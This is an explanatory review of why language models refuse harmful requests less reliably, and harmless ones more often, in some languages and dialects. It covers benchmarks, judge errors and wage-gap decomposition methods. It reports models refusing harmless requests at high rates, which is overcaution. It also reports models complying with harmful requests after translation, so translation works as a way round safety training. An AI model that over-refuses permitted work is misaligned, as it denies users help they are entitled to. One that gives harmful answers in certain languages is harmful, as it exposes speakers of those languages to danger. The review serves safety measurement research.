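# Separating data scarcity from other causes of unequal safety behaviour in language models

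## What is unequal safety behaviour, and what could cause it?

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train the models behind chat assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud, and to answer the rest. This training works unevenly across languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Yoruba or Bengali. It may also refuse a harmless question in one language but answer it in another. Its behaviour can also differ between dialects of a single language.

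The usual explanation for unequal safety behaviour is a shortage of training text. In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) reviewed 207 studies and traced the disparity to a "pre-training bottleneck", a weakness that arises in the first and largest stage of training and that later safety work can hardly repair. Many of the worst-served languages are low-resource, meaning they have little digital text for training. Javanese is one of them, despite having 83 million speakers. Scarcity is a plausible cause, but shortages or mistakes at later stages of development could leave the same languages with the same weak protection.

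### Two ways to fail

If a model refuses to explain how to make a certain illegal drug at home when asked in English, but explains it when asked the same thing in Yoruba, it has behaved less safely in Yoruba. A request for how to make soap at home has almost the same wording but is harmless, so refusing it is an error.

One pair of matched requests proves little, so researchers run hundreds of pairs and compare rates. The harmful compliance rate (H) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content, and the over-refusal rate (R) is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A safety gap is the difference between two languages, dialects or groups in how often a model behaves safely on matched requests. It has two parts, one for each kind of error. For example, the gap between Yoruba and English consists of H(Yoruba) − H(English) and R(Yoruba) − R(English). Reporting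 only the first part would make a model that refuses everything look better than it is.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built a test of this kind in 60 languages. They removed the words that made a request harmful, translated the rest of the request, and filled the blank with either a harmful or a harmless term. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, complied with at most 0.5% of the harmful requests on average, in English or in translation, but refused 32% of the harmless ones in one test set and 45% in another. The direction of the gap also varied between models, with Olmo-3.1-32B complying with more harmful requests in translation than in English and Llama-3.3-70B complying with fewer.

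Measuring how a model responds to both harmful and harmless requests gives a first clue about causes. A model with a poor grasp of a language might stop following instructions in it, which would spoil its answers to both kinds of request. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports a more selective failure in lower-resource languages, where models refused fewer harmful requests but still answered harmless ones. The models might still have failed to detect the harm, so the researchers examined their internal activity. It differed between harmful and harmless requests, even in several cases where refusal was rare. This is evidence against explanations in which scarce text leaves a model unable to recognise danger, because the models detected the harm but often did not refuse.

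### How a model is made, and where a language can lose out

Developers first collect text, mostly from the web, and use a classifier to predict the language of each document. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection covering 1,868 language-script pairs. Common classifiers cover between 107 and 1,880 languages, and documents in other languages are either dropped or given the wrong label. When a small language is closely related to a large one, mislabelled documents from the large one sometimes make up more than 90% of the small one's corpus. The correctly labelled documents often come from a narrow range of sources. For 70% of the pairs, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

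A dialect can be scarce in the data even when its language is well supplied. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 mostly English collections for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It made up as little as 0.007% of documents. The true share may be even lower, because native speakers found features of the variety in fewer than half of a sample of texts that a classifier had flagged. Most of the 16 automatic filters the paper tested were also more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American Language.

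The next possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the units, called tokens, that a model reads. The most common method starts from bytes, the numbers in which computers store characters, and merges sequences that recur in a sample of text. A frequent English word becomes one token, while a word from a language that the sample barely covers stays split into several. The number of bytes a word starts with also depends on its script. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* that the standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter, two for an Arabic letter and three for a Chinese character.

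In pretraining, the model learns to predict the collected text. Developers usually budget this stage in tokens, so the same number of tokens covers less content in a language whose words break into many tokens. All the languages also share one set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Shani and colleagues report that very different languages can interfere with one another in these shared parameters. Dialects are also at a disadvantage at this stage. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine pretrained models the same problems in standard and African American English, and all nine predicted the African American English version less well.

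In safety training, which comes next, developers show the model example requests with suitable responses, and annotators rate or compare the model's answers. Annotator coverage is how well the people whose judgements train or test a model's safety represent the languages and groups it serves. Lucas and colleagues note that for languages other than English, developers rely on translated examples and smaller pools of raters, and do less red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke harmful answers).

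Many developers then use the ratings to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and adjust the language model until its answers score well. The language model therefore learns the reward model's mistakes. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) lists cases in which a reward model reversed its preference between two answers when the same text appeared in African American Language. For low-resource languages, Lucas and colleagues cite reward models that pick the better answer 49–50% of the time, about what chance would give. They take this as a sign of the pretraining bottleneck, but a severe shortage of rated answers in those languages would produce the same figure.

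The last stage is the deployment filter, often a separate "guard model" that screens requests and answers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) mentions two guard models, one covering 17 languages and the other 119, whose multilingual data rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data. A filter can hide a weakness in the model behind it or add new errors, so a commercial product may show different safety gaps from the same model without the filter.

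### The candidate causes

These stages suggest seven candidates. The first six describe ways of producing a real gap, and the seventh can create the appearance of one.

- Volume of text. The model has seen too little of the language, or of the dialect, to learn it well.
- Quality and domain of text. The same number of words teaches less if they are misfiled, badly written or all scripture. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports that English–French models trailed single-language models until the researchers trained them on translated text of equal quality in both languages, after which no gap remained. The comparison concerned general performance and not refusals.
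- Tokenization. Fragmented words raise the cost of reading a language and may make its patterns harder to learn.
- Number and content of safety examples. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, sorted safety datasets with a standard scale of six resource classes. Of these datasets, 89.7% include a language from the richest class and 7.7% include one from the poorest, whose languages have almost no digital presence.
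- Annotator coverage. The right raters may be missing, or too few. The three native speakers who worked for Deas and colleagues largely agreed on whether a text sounded native, but showed almost no agreement on whether it was stereotypical or fit for a model to produce. One rater per dialect would have concealed that.
- Culture-specific harms. Some dangers have no English original to translate. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, describe a model that recommended toxic local products in Hausa as safe for people. When Neuwinger and colleagues compared local names with generic terms in otherwise identical requests, the two versions failed about equally often, but fewer than half of the failures overlapped.
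- Measurement error. The test may mistranslate a request, mislabel it or misread the answer.

Some apparent gaps between languages may come from measurement error, which gets too little attention. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found that a language gap on a standard mathematics test mostly disappeared after they corrected translation errors and details of the scoring. For safety tests, *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that a judge can confuse broken grammar with unsafe behaviour in languages that a model writes poorly. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a six-language trial in which one part of a well-known safety test turned out to measure capability instead. The people who checked the requests of Neuwinger and colleagues agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones,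 so some of the over-refusals in that test may be reasonable caution.

The list omits the popular idea that some languages are inherently harder for a machine to learn. Shani and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that performance differences between languages often shrink when researchers equalise how they segment, encode and sample text in each language. Their survey does not cover safety, but it gives little reason to treat inherent difficulty as the first explanation.

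### Why a correlation cannot choose between them

Most of these causes are worst in the same languages, which makes them hard to separate. A language with little text online also tends to have less varied text, fewer merges in the tokenizer, fewer safety examples, fewer available raters and weaker machine translation for building tests. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on five school subjects and found that accuracy fell as fertility (the average number of tokens per word) rose in all 50 regressions. But languages with little training text tend to have high fertility, so the slope probably mixes the effect of tokenization with the effect of data supply.

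Plotting safety against the volume of text in each language has the same problem. Suppose text volume had no effect on refusals and only safety examples mattered. Harmful compliance would still be higher in languages with less text, because few people write safety examples for those languages either. The plot would look like proof that data scarcity was the cause.

Exceptions to the pattern are therefore more informative than another ten typical low-resource languages. Mandarin has abundant text, but *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the languages that needed the most tokens for the same content. African American Language shares a script and an encoding with mainstream English, so differences in script or encoding can't confound a comparison between the two.

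Getting the cause wrong wastes money and time. In *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) built a tokenizer for English and Nepali that needed about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. They assumed a data shortage and twice raised the share of Nepali text, with no effect, because the fault was in a rule for splitting words. They write that gathering more Nepali "could not have succeeded". Their problem was the number of tokens Nepali needed, not safety, but a safety team could easily make the same mistake, and the teams that work on low-resource languages have the least money to waste. Speakers of minority and Indigenous languages can also be harmed, since Lucas and colleagues warn that gathering more data without consent or a share in the benefits is ethically fraught. A team could also make the opposite mistake and retrain a model to fix what was really a bad translation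 in the test.

### Predicting, producing and closing a gap

Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: what predicts a gap, what produced it, and what would close it.

A factor can predict where a gap will be large without causing it. Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on a single language, and looked for what best predicted how many tokens a language needed. The best predictor was the similarity between the training text and the test text, which accounted for about 24% of the variation between languages. The team then trained new tokenizers for seven languages with high token counts, using text chosen to match the test text more closely, and the counts fell by about 1%. Similarity may still matter, because the new text did not raise the measured similarity by a statistically significant amount. The share of spaces in a language's text was a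 weaker predictor, accounting for about 16% of the variation, but letting tokens run across spaces reduced the differences between languages substantially. Choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language also reduced them substantially.

To find what produced a gap, one has to ask how the model would have turned out if a single part of its making had been different. That calls for training models that differ only in that part. Yang found dialect differences in tokenizers, pretrained models, reward models and finished models, but trained no models, and says plainly that the experiments cannot identify the point at which the disparities enter. (They also measured reasoning and language processing, not refusals.)

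A remedy that closes a gap in safety behaviour need not reverse its original cause, just as glasses correct short sight that wasn't caused by a lack of glasses. Neuwinger and colleagues gave several models extra safety training in many languages, and harmful compliance fell sharply. It fell almost as much in languages left out of the extra training. This is good news for a developer who wants a safer model, but it is weak evidence about what caused the gap. The languages left out improved without any new examples of their own, and the result fits several of the candidate causes equally well.

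## How large are the gaps once measurement errors are allowed for?

In published tests, the rate at which a model complies with harmful requests in another language can be 56 percentage points above its English rate, a few points below it, or no different. Some of this spread is real, but some comes from how researchers translated the requests and judged the answers. It makes little sense to divide a gap among causes before checking for these effects.

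### Results in 60 languages

MSafeTemp, a test that Neuwinger and colleagues released in October 2026, starts from two sets of English requests. All 60 languages have 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of plainly worded harmful requests. Forty-four languages also have 500 requests from WildGuardMix, almost all worded to get round a model's safety training.

Each model answered the original English requests, translated versions, localised versions that mention real groups or institutions from the language's region, and harmless versions of the same sentences. An automatic judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, then labelled the harmful answers and the refusals. The table gives HarmBench results in percent. The "reworded English" requests went through the same rewriting as the translated ones but stayed in English, so they are a fairer baseline than the original requests.

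| Model | Harmful compliance: original English | Reworded English | Translated | Localised | Over-refusal: English | Over-refusal: all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 36.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 11.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 7.7 |
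| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 20.9 | 10.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 33.0 | 25.1 |

Olmo-3.1-32B has the clearest gap. It complied with none of the harmful requests in the original English but with 13.7% of the translated ones. It also refused fewer harmless requests outside English, so it seems to refuse less in other languages whether or not a request is harmful. Llama-3.3-70B showed the opposite pattern. It complied with fewer harmful requests after translation, but its over-refusal rate rose from 0.7% in English to 7.7% overall, so much of its apparent safety in translation may be indiscriminate caution.

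A model can avoid a large gap. Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, complied with at most 0.5% of harmful HarmBench requests in any version. It also refused only 3.5% of the harmless ones, so it avoided the heavy over-refusal of GPT-OSS-20B.

Llama's average also hides wide variation between languages. Its harmful compliance is 16.0% in Yoruba, 15.7% in Nepali, 14.5% in Japanese and 14.0% in Bengali, all above the 13.0% for the original English requests. In Dutch it is only 0.4%, but there the model also refuses 27.8% of harmless requests. Rewording the English requests lowered Llama's rate from 13.0% to 8.0%, so most of the apparent 7.7-point advantage of translation is not due to the change of language. Compared with the reworded English requests, Llama does worse in 15 of the 59 other languages.

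The choice of requests can reverse a gap. After translation, Gemma-4-31B complied with fewer of the HarmBench requests but more of the WildGuardMix ones (3.2%, up from 0.8%). Olmo's compliance rose on both sets, from 2.8% to 10.7% on WildGuardMix, while Llama's fell on both, from 6.7% to 5.6% on WildGuardMix. The localised column covers a narrower set of requests because the team found fitting local references for only about a quarter of the sentence templates.

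Counting rules can also exaggerate a gap. GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of the translated requests, but each of the 200 original requests had roughly 870 versions, and 74.5% of the originals got a harmful answer in at least one version. Comparing that 74.5% with the failure rate from a single attempt at each request in English would make the gap look enormous, although this model has almost none.

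These are all open models, whose weights anyone can download. For commercial models, a developer's overall safety figures are of little use here, because a model could score well overall and still do poorly in one language. Anthropic, for instance, says Claude Opus 5 has a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and an over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model, but this doesn't show how it does in each language.

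*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial models in English and seven African languages. On 100 translated harmful requests, GPT-5.2 gave one harmful answer in English and eight in Yoruba. Claude Opus 4.8 gave two in English, ten in Xhosa and none in Amharic. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave two in English and 58 in Yoruba, the 56-point gap mentioned above.

### When translation changes the request

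A careless translation can make the measured gap larger or smaller. Suppose a translator renders "forge a certificate" as "make a certificate", which is a harmless request. If the judge relies on the label of the English original, it may count an answer as harmful and inflate the gap. If the judge looks only at the answer, it will count the model as safe, and the test will have one fewer request that could reveal a failure, which can shrink the gap.

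Neuwinger and colleagues had a second model check every translated template, but their human check used only 15 raters and covered ten European languages and Chinese. No rater checked Yoruba, Bengali or any other African or South Asian language. On a five-point scale for natural wording, the English requests scored 4.99, the French 3.64 and the Greek 3.38, with only one rater each for French and Greek. Awkward wording does not obviously explain the failures, though two languages are too few to settle the question. French and Greek had similar wording scores, but Olmo complied with 24.4% of harmful requests in Greek and only 2.4% in French.

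Human translation is slower than machine translation but more reliable. Akinode and colleagues hired two native speakers per language to correct machine translations. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) ran a test in 12 South Asian languages. Native speakers translated 500 requests into each language, and bilingual reviewers checked 50 to 100 of the translations per language. Gaps still appeared in both tests, so bad machine translation can't be their only cause.

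### Models that fail to understand

A model that doesn't understand a harmful request may give an irrelevant reply. A test that counts only harmful answers records this as a success because the reply contains no dangerous information, even though the model didn't refuse the request.

Akinode and colleagues therefore labelled such answers "deflected", separately from harmful answers and refusals. Across 16 models, harmful answers rose only slightly from English to African languages, from 15.8% to 17.2%. Refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7%, and deflected answers rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. In GPT-3.5, an old model, harmful answers fell slightly, from 39.9% to 38.1%, while refusals fell from 56.3% to 17.8%.

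The ranking of languages can also flip depending on whether one counts harmful answers or refusals. Native speakers labelled 1,500 answers from five of the models and found harmful content in 21.6% of the Amharic answers and 29.2% of the Swahili ones. The models refused only 15.2% of the requests in Amharic, compared with 61.6% in Swahili. Another 63.2% of the Amharic answers were deflections.

Safety that results from a model failing to understand requests may not last. On requests written for African settings, Grok-3 deflected about 50% of the time in Amharic, and its successor Grok-4.3 about 27%. Harmful answers rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. The newer model probably understood more of the requests and answered some of those it understood.

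Harmless requests raise the same problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused far fewer of them in Yoruba than in English (15% against 41%), but it also gave fewer useful answers (39% against 47%), because deflections rose from 12% to 46%. MSafeTemp reports no separate category for deflections, so an irrelevant answer there can count as neither harmful nor a refusal. This may partly explain Olmo's Amharic results of 7.8% harmful compliance and 0.8% over-refusal.

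However, a model can deflect a request that it understands. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of harmful requests in English, a language it certainly understands, and some of those answers were probably polite changes of subject. Harmless requests are a better test of comprehension because deliberate deflection is less likely.

### Judges with different standards

Most of these tests rely on another language model to judge the answers, and that model is also weaker in some languages than others. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave automatic judges the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. The judges tended to give higher scores in languages with less text online. Average scores differed between languages by up to half a point on a five-point scale.

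A judge can score everything in one language more generously and still pass the usual test in every language, because that test only counts how often the judge prefers a good answer to a bad one. When Zhou and colleagues applied a single pass mark to all languages, the share of answers that passed differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. For GPT-4.1-mini on safety questions, the difference was 19.6 points. In a safety test, a judge that was more generous in low-resource languages would let harmful answers through and make the gap look smaller than it is. The effect may differ in size there, because the judges in most safety tests assign labels such as "harmful" or "refused", while these judges scored the quality of answers.

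Evidence from the safety tests suggests that their judges also become less reliable. GPT-4.1, the judge in TukaBench, matched the native speakers' majority label for 80% of answers in Swahili, 61% in Yoruba and 57% in Amharic. That casts doubt on Claude Haiku 4.5's 56-point gap in Yoruba. In a scenario close to the worst case, where the judge was wrong about 39% of Haiku's Yoruba answers and every mistake was a false report of harm, the gap would shrink to about 17 points, which is still large.

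Neuwinger and colleagues tested their judge by having two other judges relabel 5,000 answers from versions of Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Between the main judge and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, kappa fell from 0.53 in English to 0.31 in low-resource languages. For Apertus-8B, translation raised harmful compliance on HarmBench by 4.1 points according to the main judge and 3.5 points according to the second judge. The change was −1.6 points under Llama Guard's labels, though the team considers that estimate too noisy to be conclusive.

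A four-point gap, then, can depend on which judge is used. Olmo's 13.7-point gap is harder to dismiss. The same judge flagged only 0.4% of the translated answers from Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, so it clearly doesn't label foreign-language answers harmful at random. But plain refusals are easy to judge, and those two models may have produced fewer difficult cases. The judge may also have favoured GPT-OSS-20B, which belongs to the same model family.

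Judge errors especially distort measures of consistency. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that a model's answers to the same request received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. But a judge that was right 84% of the time and made independent mistakes in each language would give 12 equally safe answers the same label only about 12% of the time (0.84¹²). Real mistakes cluster on borderline answers, so the distortion is probably smaller than this, but we still can't infer from the 12.8% figure how inconsistent the models were.

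### Answer formats

Fixed rules can score answers without relying on a judge model, but they can still penalise one language. In *Script Fragmentation and Format*, Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models on general-knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions in English and Bengali. They scored each answer twice, once by requiring it to begin in a set form and once by asking a judge model whether it was correct.

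For Qwen2.5-72B, English led by 29.5 points under the strict rule and 8.9 under the judge. The model broke the format in 24.7% of its Bengali answers and 0.9% of its English ones, so the strict rule was largely measuring whether the model followed the format. DeepSeek-R1-70B broke the format more often in English, and Bengali led by 17.9 points under the strict rule, while English led by 5.7 under the judge. Averaged over all ten models, the gap was 18.0 points under the strict rule and 16.9 under the judge. Format errors can badly distort the result for a single model, but they do not explain away the general gap.

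These were tests of capability, but a safety test that identified refusals from a list of stock phrases would have the same weakness, because the list would fit some languages better than others. Length limits can also distort results. On the WildGuardMix set, GPT-OSS-20B reached the limit before it had finished reasoning on 24% of the harmless requests, so its 45.1% over-refusal rate covers only the other 76%.

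### How a judge can create a gap, and how to remove it

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to exactly 20% of harmful requests in English and in another language, B. The true gap is zero. The judge catches 90% of the harmful English answers and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. In language B it catches only 80% and wrongly flags 20%. With 1,000 answers in each language, the results are:

| | English | Language B |
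|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful answers the judge flags | 180 | 160 |
| Safe answers | 800 | 800 |
| Safe answers the judge flags | 40 | 160 |
| Total flagged | 220 (22%) | 320 (32%) |

The 10-point gap in the judge's results comes entirely from its errors. Testing more requests would not remove it, because the same error rates would produce the same gap even with a million answers. Different error rates could also hide a real gap.

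The remedy is to have people check a random sample from each language. They should draw from the flagged answers and from the unflagged ones, since the judge makes mistakes in both groups. The corrected rate is then:

corrected H = (share flagged × share of flagged answers that are harmful) + (share unflagged × share of unflagged answers that are harmful)

Suppose native speakers check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers in each language. In English, they should find about 82 harmful answers among the flagged answers and 3 among the unflagged ones. The corrected rate is 0.22 × 0.82 + 0.78 × 0.03, or about 20%. In language B, they should find about 50 and 6, which gives 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.06, also about 20%, so the correction removes the 10-point gap between the flagged rates.

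The check has to be separate for each language, because pooling the two samples and applying one average correction to both would leave a false gap of about 6 points. With these 400 checks, the estimated gap has a margin of error of about 6 points either way (at the 95% level), so the checks can expose a false gap of 10 points but can't confirm a real one of 4. The method also assumes that the human labels are right. Having three native speakers vote on each answer, as in TukaBench, gives more protection against wrong labels than relying on one.

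### Three outcomes

To identify answers that only look safe, researchers need to do more than correct the judge. They need to sort responses to harmful requests into at least three categories: harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant answers. For harmless requests, the categories are useful answers, refusals and irrelevant answers.

The shares of harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant answers add up to 100%, so the differences between two languages add up to zero. In the TukaBench averages, harmful answers rose by 1.4 points, refusals fell by 15.4 and irrelevant answers rose by 14.0. Someone explaining only the gap in harmful answers would have 1.4 points to divide among the possible causes and might conclude that there was nothing to explain, even though refusals fell by 11 times as much.

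The outcomes may also have different causes. Poor comprehension would mainly add irrelevant answers, while weak safety training would turn refusals into harmful answers. If a decomposition counts both irrelevant answers and refusals as "safe", a shortage of training text could appear to improve safety because poor comprehension keeps the model from giving a relevant answer.

At least three categories are needed, because a model can also respond to a harmful request with relevant and harmless advice. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri use a "safe" label for such answers, separate from refusals, and another label for ambiguous ones. Each extra category adds work to the human check, because reviewers must sample from every label the judge assigns, in every language.

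## How do economists split a wage gap?

After confirming that a gap is real, researchers still have to divide it among its possible causes. The standard tool comes from the study of pay. It splits the difference between two averages, such as the average hourly wages of men and women, into two parts. The explained part is attributed to differences in measured characteristics, such as schooling, and the unexplained part is the rest.

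### From death rates to wages

Demographers used the idea first. One town can have a higher death rate than another because its residents are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for measuring how much each contributes to the difference.

Two economists developed a similar method based on regression in 1973. Alan Blinder applied it to wage gaps by race and sex, and Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, used it to estimate how much discrimination women faced in the United States. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) report in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that neither man knew of Kitagawa's work. They show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the later one, for yes-or-no outcomes and categorical characteristics. Refusals are yes-or-no outcomes,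 so the older method is useful for language models.

### One regression per group

A regression fits a line that describes how an average outcome changes with some characteristic. Take two groups of workers, A and B, and fit a separate line to each:

wage in A = a(A) + b(A) × years of schooling

wage in B = a(B) + b(B) × years of schooling

The slope b is the return to schooling, the extra hourly pay associated with one more year. The constant a is the predicted pay for someone with no schooling. A single regression for everyone, with a marker for group membership, would force the return to be the same in both groups. *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data* (2021) describes this constraint as the difference between the single regression and the Oaxaca-Blinder method.

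The derivation takes three steps. First, a line fitted by ordinary least squares always passes through the group's averages, so A's average wage equals a(A) + b(A) × S(A), where S(A) is A's average schooling. The same holds for B. Second, subtract one from the other:

gap = a(A) + b(A) × S(A) − a(B) − b(B) × S(B)

Third, add and subtract b(A) × S(B), which leaves the total unchanged, and collect the terms:

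gap = b(A) × [S(A) − S(B)] + {[a(A) − a(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)] × S(B)}

The first term is the explained part, which is the difference in schooling valued at A's returns. The term in curly brackets is the unexplained part, which contains the difference in constants and the difference in returns.

Suppose workers in group A earn 2 + 2x dollars an hour, where x is years of schooling, and average 14 years, so their average wage is $30. Workers in group B earn 4 + 1.5x and average 12 years, so their average wage is $22. The gap is $8. If employers paid group B by A's formula, its average wage would be 2 + 2 × 12 = $26. The $4 between $30 and $26 is the explained part of the gap, and the $4 between $26 and $22 is the unexplained part.

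### Whose returns?

One could equally well apply B's formula to group A's workers, who would earn 4 + 1.5 × 14 = $25. The explained part would then be $25 − $22 = $3, and the unexplained part would be $5.

| | At A's returns | At B's returns | At the midpoint of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | $4.00 | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Unexplained | $4.00 | $5.00 | $4.50 |
| Gap | $8.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 |

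The disputed dollar arises because the groups differ both in schooling, by 2 years, and in the return to each year, by $0.50 (2 × $0.50 = $1). Some researchers report it as a third term, which gives $3 for schooling, $4 for returns and constants, and $1 for the interaction between them. This is transparent, but a reader who wants to know how much schooling matters still has to decide how much of that dollar to attribute to schooling.

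Both splits add up, so choosing between them requires an assumption about what employers would pay if they treated the groups alike. The same wages could arise in two ways. Employers might pay A the going rate and underpay B, which makes A's formula the sensible benchmark, or they might pay B the going rate and overpay A out of favouritism, in which case B's formula is the better choice.

Economists can compromise, for example by taking the midpoint, weighting the two formulas by each group's share of the workforce, or fitting one regression to everybody. Oaxaca (2009) notes in *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions* that there are infinitely many possible benchmarks. The true benchmark may also lie outside both groups' present formulas. For example, abolishing unions would probably change the pay of non-union workers too, so today's non-union wages are a poor guide to a world without unions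 (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010, *Decomposition Methods in Economics*). Unless there is a good argument for one benchmark, it seems best to report the explained part as a range, here $3 to $4.

### How coding changes the answer

Real studies use many characteristics, and readers want to know how much each one contributes to the gap. This is easy to calculate for the explained part of a linear model, where each contribution is the difference in that characteristic multiplied by its return. The unexplained part is harder to divide among characteristics.

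How the unexplained gap divides between constants and returns depends on where the researcher starts counting years of schooling. In the example at A's returns, the $4 unexplained gap consists of −$2 from the constants (2 − 4) and +$6 from the returns to schooling (0.5 × 12), so unequal returns appear to be the whole problem. If the researcher counts only years of schooling beyond the twelfth, the same workers and wages give the formulas 26 + 2x and 22 + 1.5x, and group B's average is zero. The constants then contribute $4 and the returns contribute nothing.

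A categorical variable's contribution to the unexplained part of a gap also depends on which category the researcher leaves out, because the regression measures the other categories against it. Oaxaca illustrates this with the salaries of American professors. Women earned roughly a quarter less than men, a gap of 26.6 points on a logarithmic scale, of which 17.6 were explained and 9.0 were not. Degree type contributed −19.3 points to the unexplained part when the comparison category was professors with no advanced degree, but −1.1 when it was PhD holders. The constant absorbed the difference, and the explained and unexplained totals did not change. A known fix is to force the categories' coefficients to sum to zero, so that it no longer matters which one is left out, but this is itself a convention.

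The problem would be worse for training text. Researchers usually measure text volume on a logarithmic scale, where switching from megabytes to gigabytes moves the zero point. The number of points of a safety gap attributed to text improving safety less in certain languages could therefore change with the unit, although the total unexplained part would not.

### Order, and averaging over orders

Economists commonly split a wage gap by adding characteristics to a regression one at a time and noting how much the gap shrinks at each step. When two characteristics overlap, this method credits the part they jointly explain to whichever is added first. If workers with more schooling also tend to have more experience, schooling looks more important when it is added before experience. The same would happen with text volume and tokenizer fertility, which also overlap.

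The order in which we change the factors also affects the split whenever the factors multiply. Suppose A's workers earn $30 an hour for 40 hours a week and B's earn $20 for 30 hours. Weekly pay is $1,200 and $600. If we start from B and raise the hourly rate first, pay rises by $300, and the extra hours then add another $300. If we raise the hours first, they add $200, and the higher rate then adds $400.

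Shapley averaging calculates each factor's contribution in every possible order and takes the mean. The rate accounts for $350 of the $600 and the hours for $250. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to share a game's winnings among players who achieve more together than alone. It is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the result gets nothing, and a player's share of two games combined is the sum of its shares in each. Three factors, as in the experiment described later, have six possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so with many factors researchers sample orders at random.

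Choosing between A's and B's returns also means choosing whether to change schooling or returns first. Schooling accounts for $3 of the gap if we change B's schooling while B's returns still apply, and $4 if we change the returns first. The Shapley average of the two orders is $3.50, the midpoint in the table above.

*Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, 2026) develops this idea into a full method with two stages. The first splits the gap into unexplained and explained parts by swapping the prediction formula and the full set of characteristics in both possible orders and averaging the results. The second divides the explained part among the individual characteristics by averaging over the orders in which they could be swapped. Because the stages are separate, the way the method treats individual characteristics does not change the overall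 split. The formula can be any prediction model, including a neural network, and when it is linear the method reduces to Oaxaca-Blinder at the midpoint.

The second stage requires imaginary workers who combine, say, A's schooling with B's experience, but no data set records which workers should be matched this way. Koh pairs members of the two groups so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. This is reasonable, but a different pairing could change the shares assigned to individual characteristics, though not the overall split.

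In simulations, the method recovered the true parts much better with machine-learning models than with linear models when the real relationships were curved or involved interactions. Linear models did better when the relationships were linear. Koh then applied the method to the body mass index of 730 British and 1,864 American men, using 53 groups of gut bacteria as the characteristics and 646 random orders. The British average was 0.53 lower. Differences in the bacteria explained 19% of this gap and left 81% unexplained.

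Averaging over all orders gives a single answer, but it weights every order equally, even when only one matches what actually happens. Developers collect text before they train a tokenizer on it, and they finish the tokenizer before pretraining begins, so the average includes orders that could never occur. Shapley shares divide credit fairly, but they don't predict what would happen if a developer changed one factor and left the rest alone.

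### Workers without a counterpart

Suppose some workers in group A have 20 years of schooling and nobody in group B has more than 16. B's formula predicts $34 an hour for 20 years, but that prediction extrapolates beyond B's data, and the return to schooling might flatten or jump beyond 16 years. Economists call this a lack of common support, and Fortin and colleagues list overlap between the groups among the conditions that a decomposition needs.

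Applying B's formula to A's workers requires the $34 guess, but applying A's formula to B's workers avoids guessing if A includes people with as little schooling as anyone in B. A regression program will extend a line beyond the data without warning, so a cautious researcher decomposes the gap only over the range of schooling found in both groups and reports how many people fall outside it.

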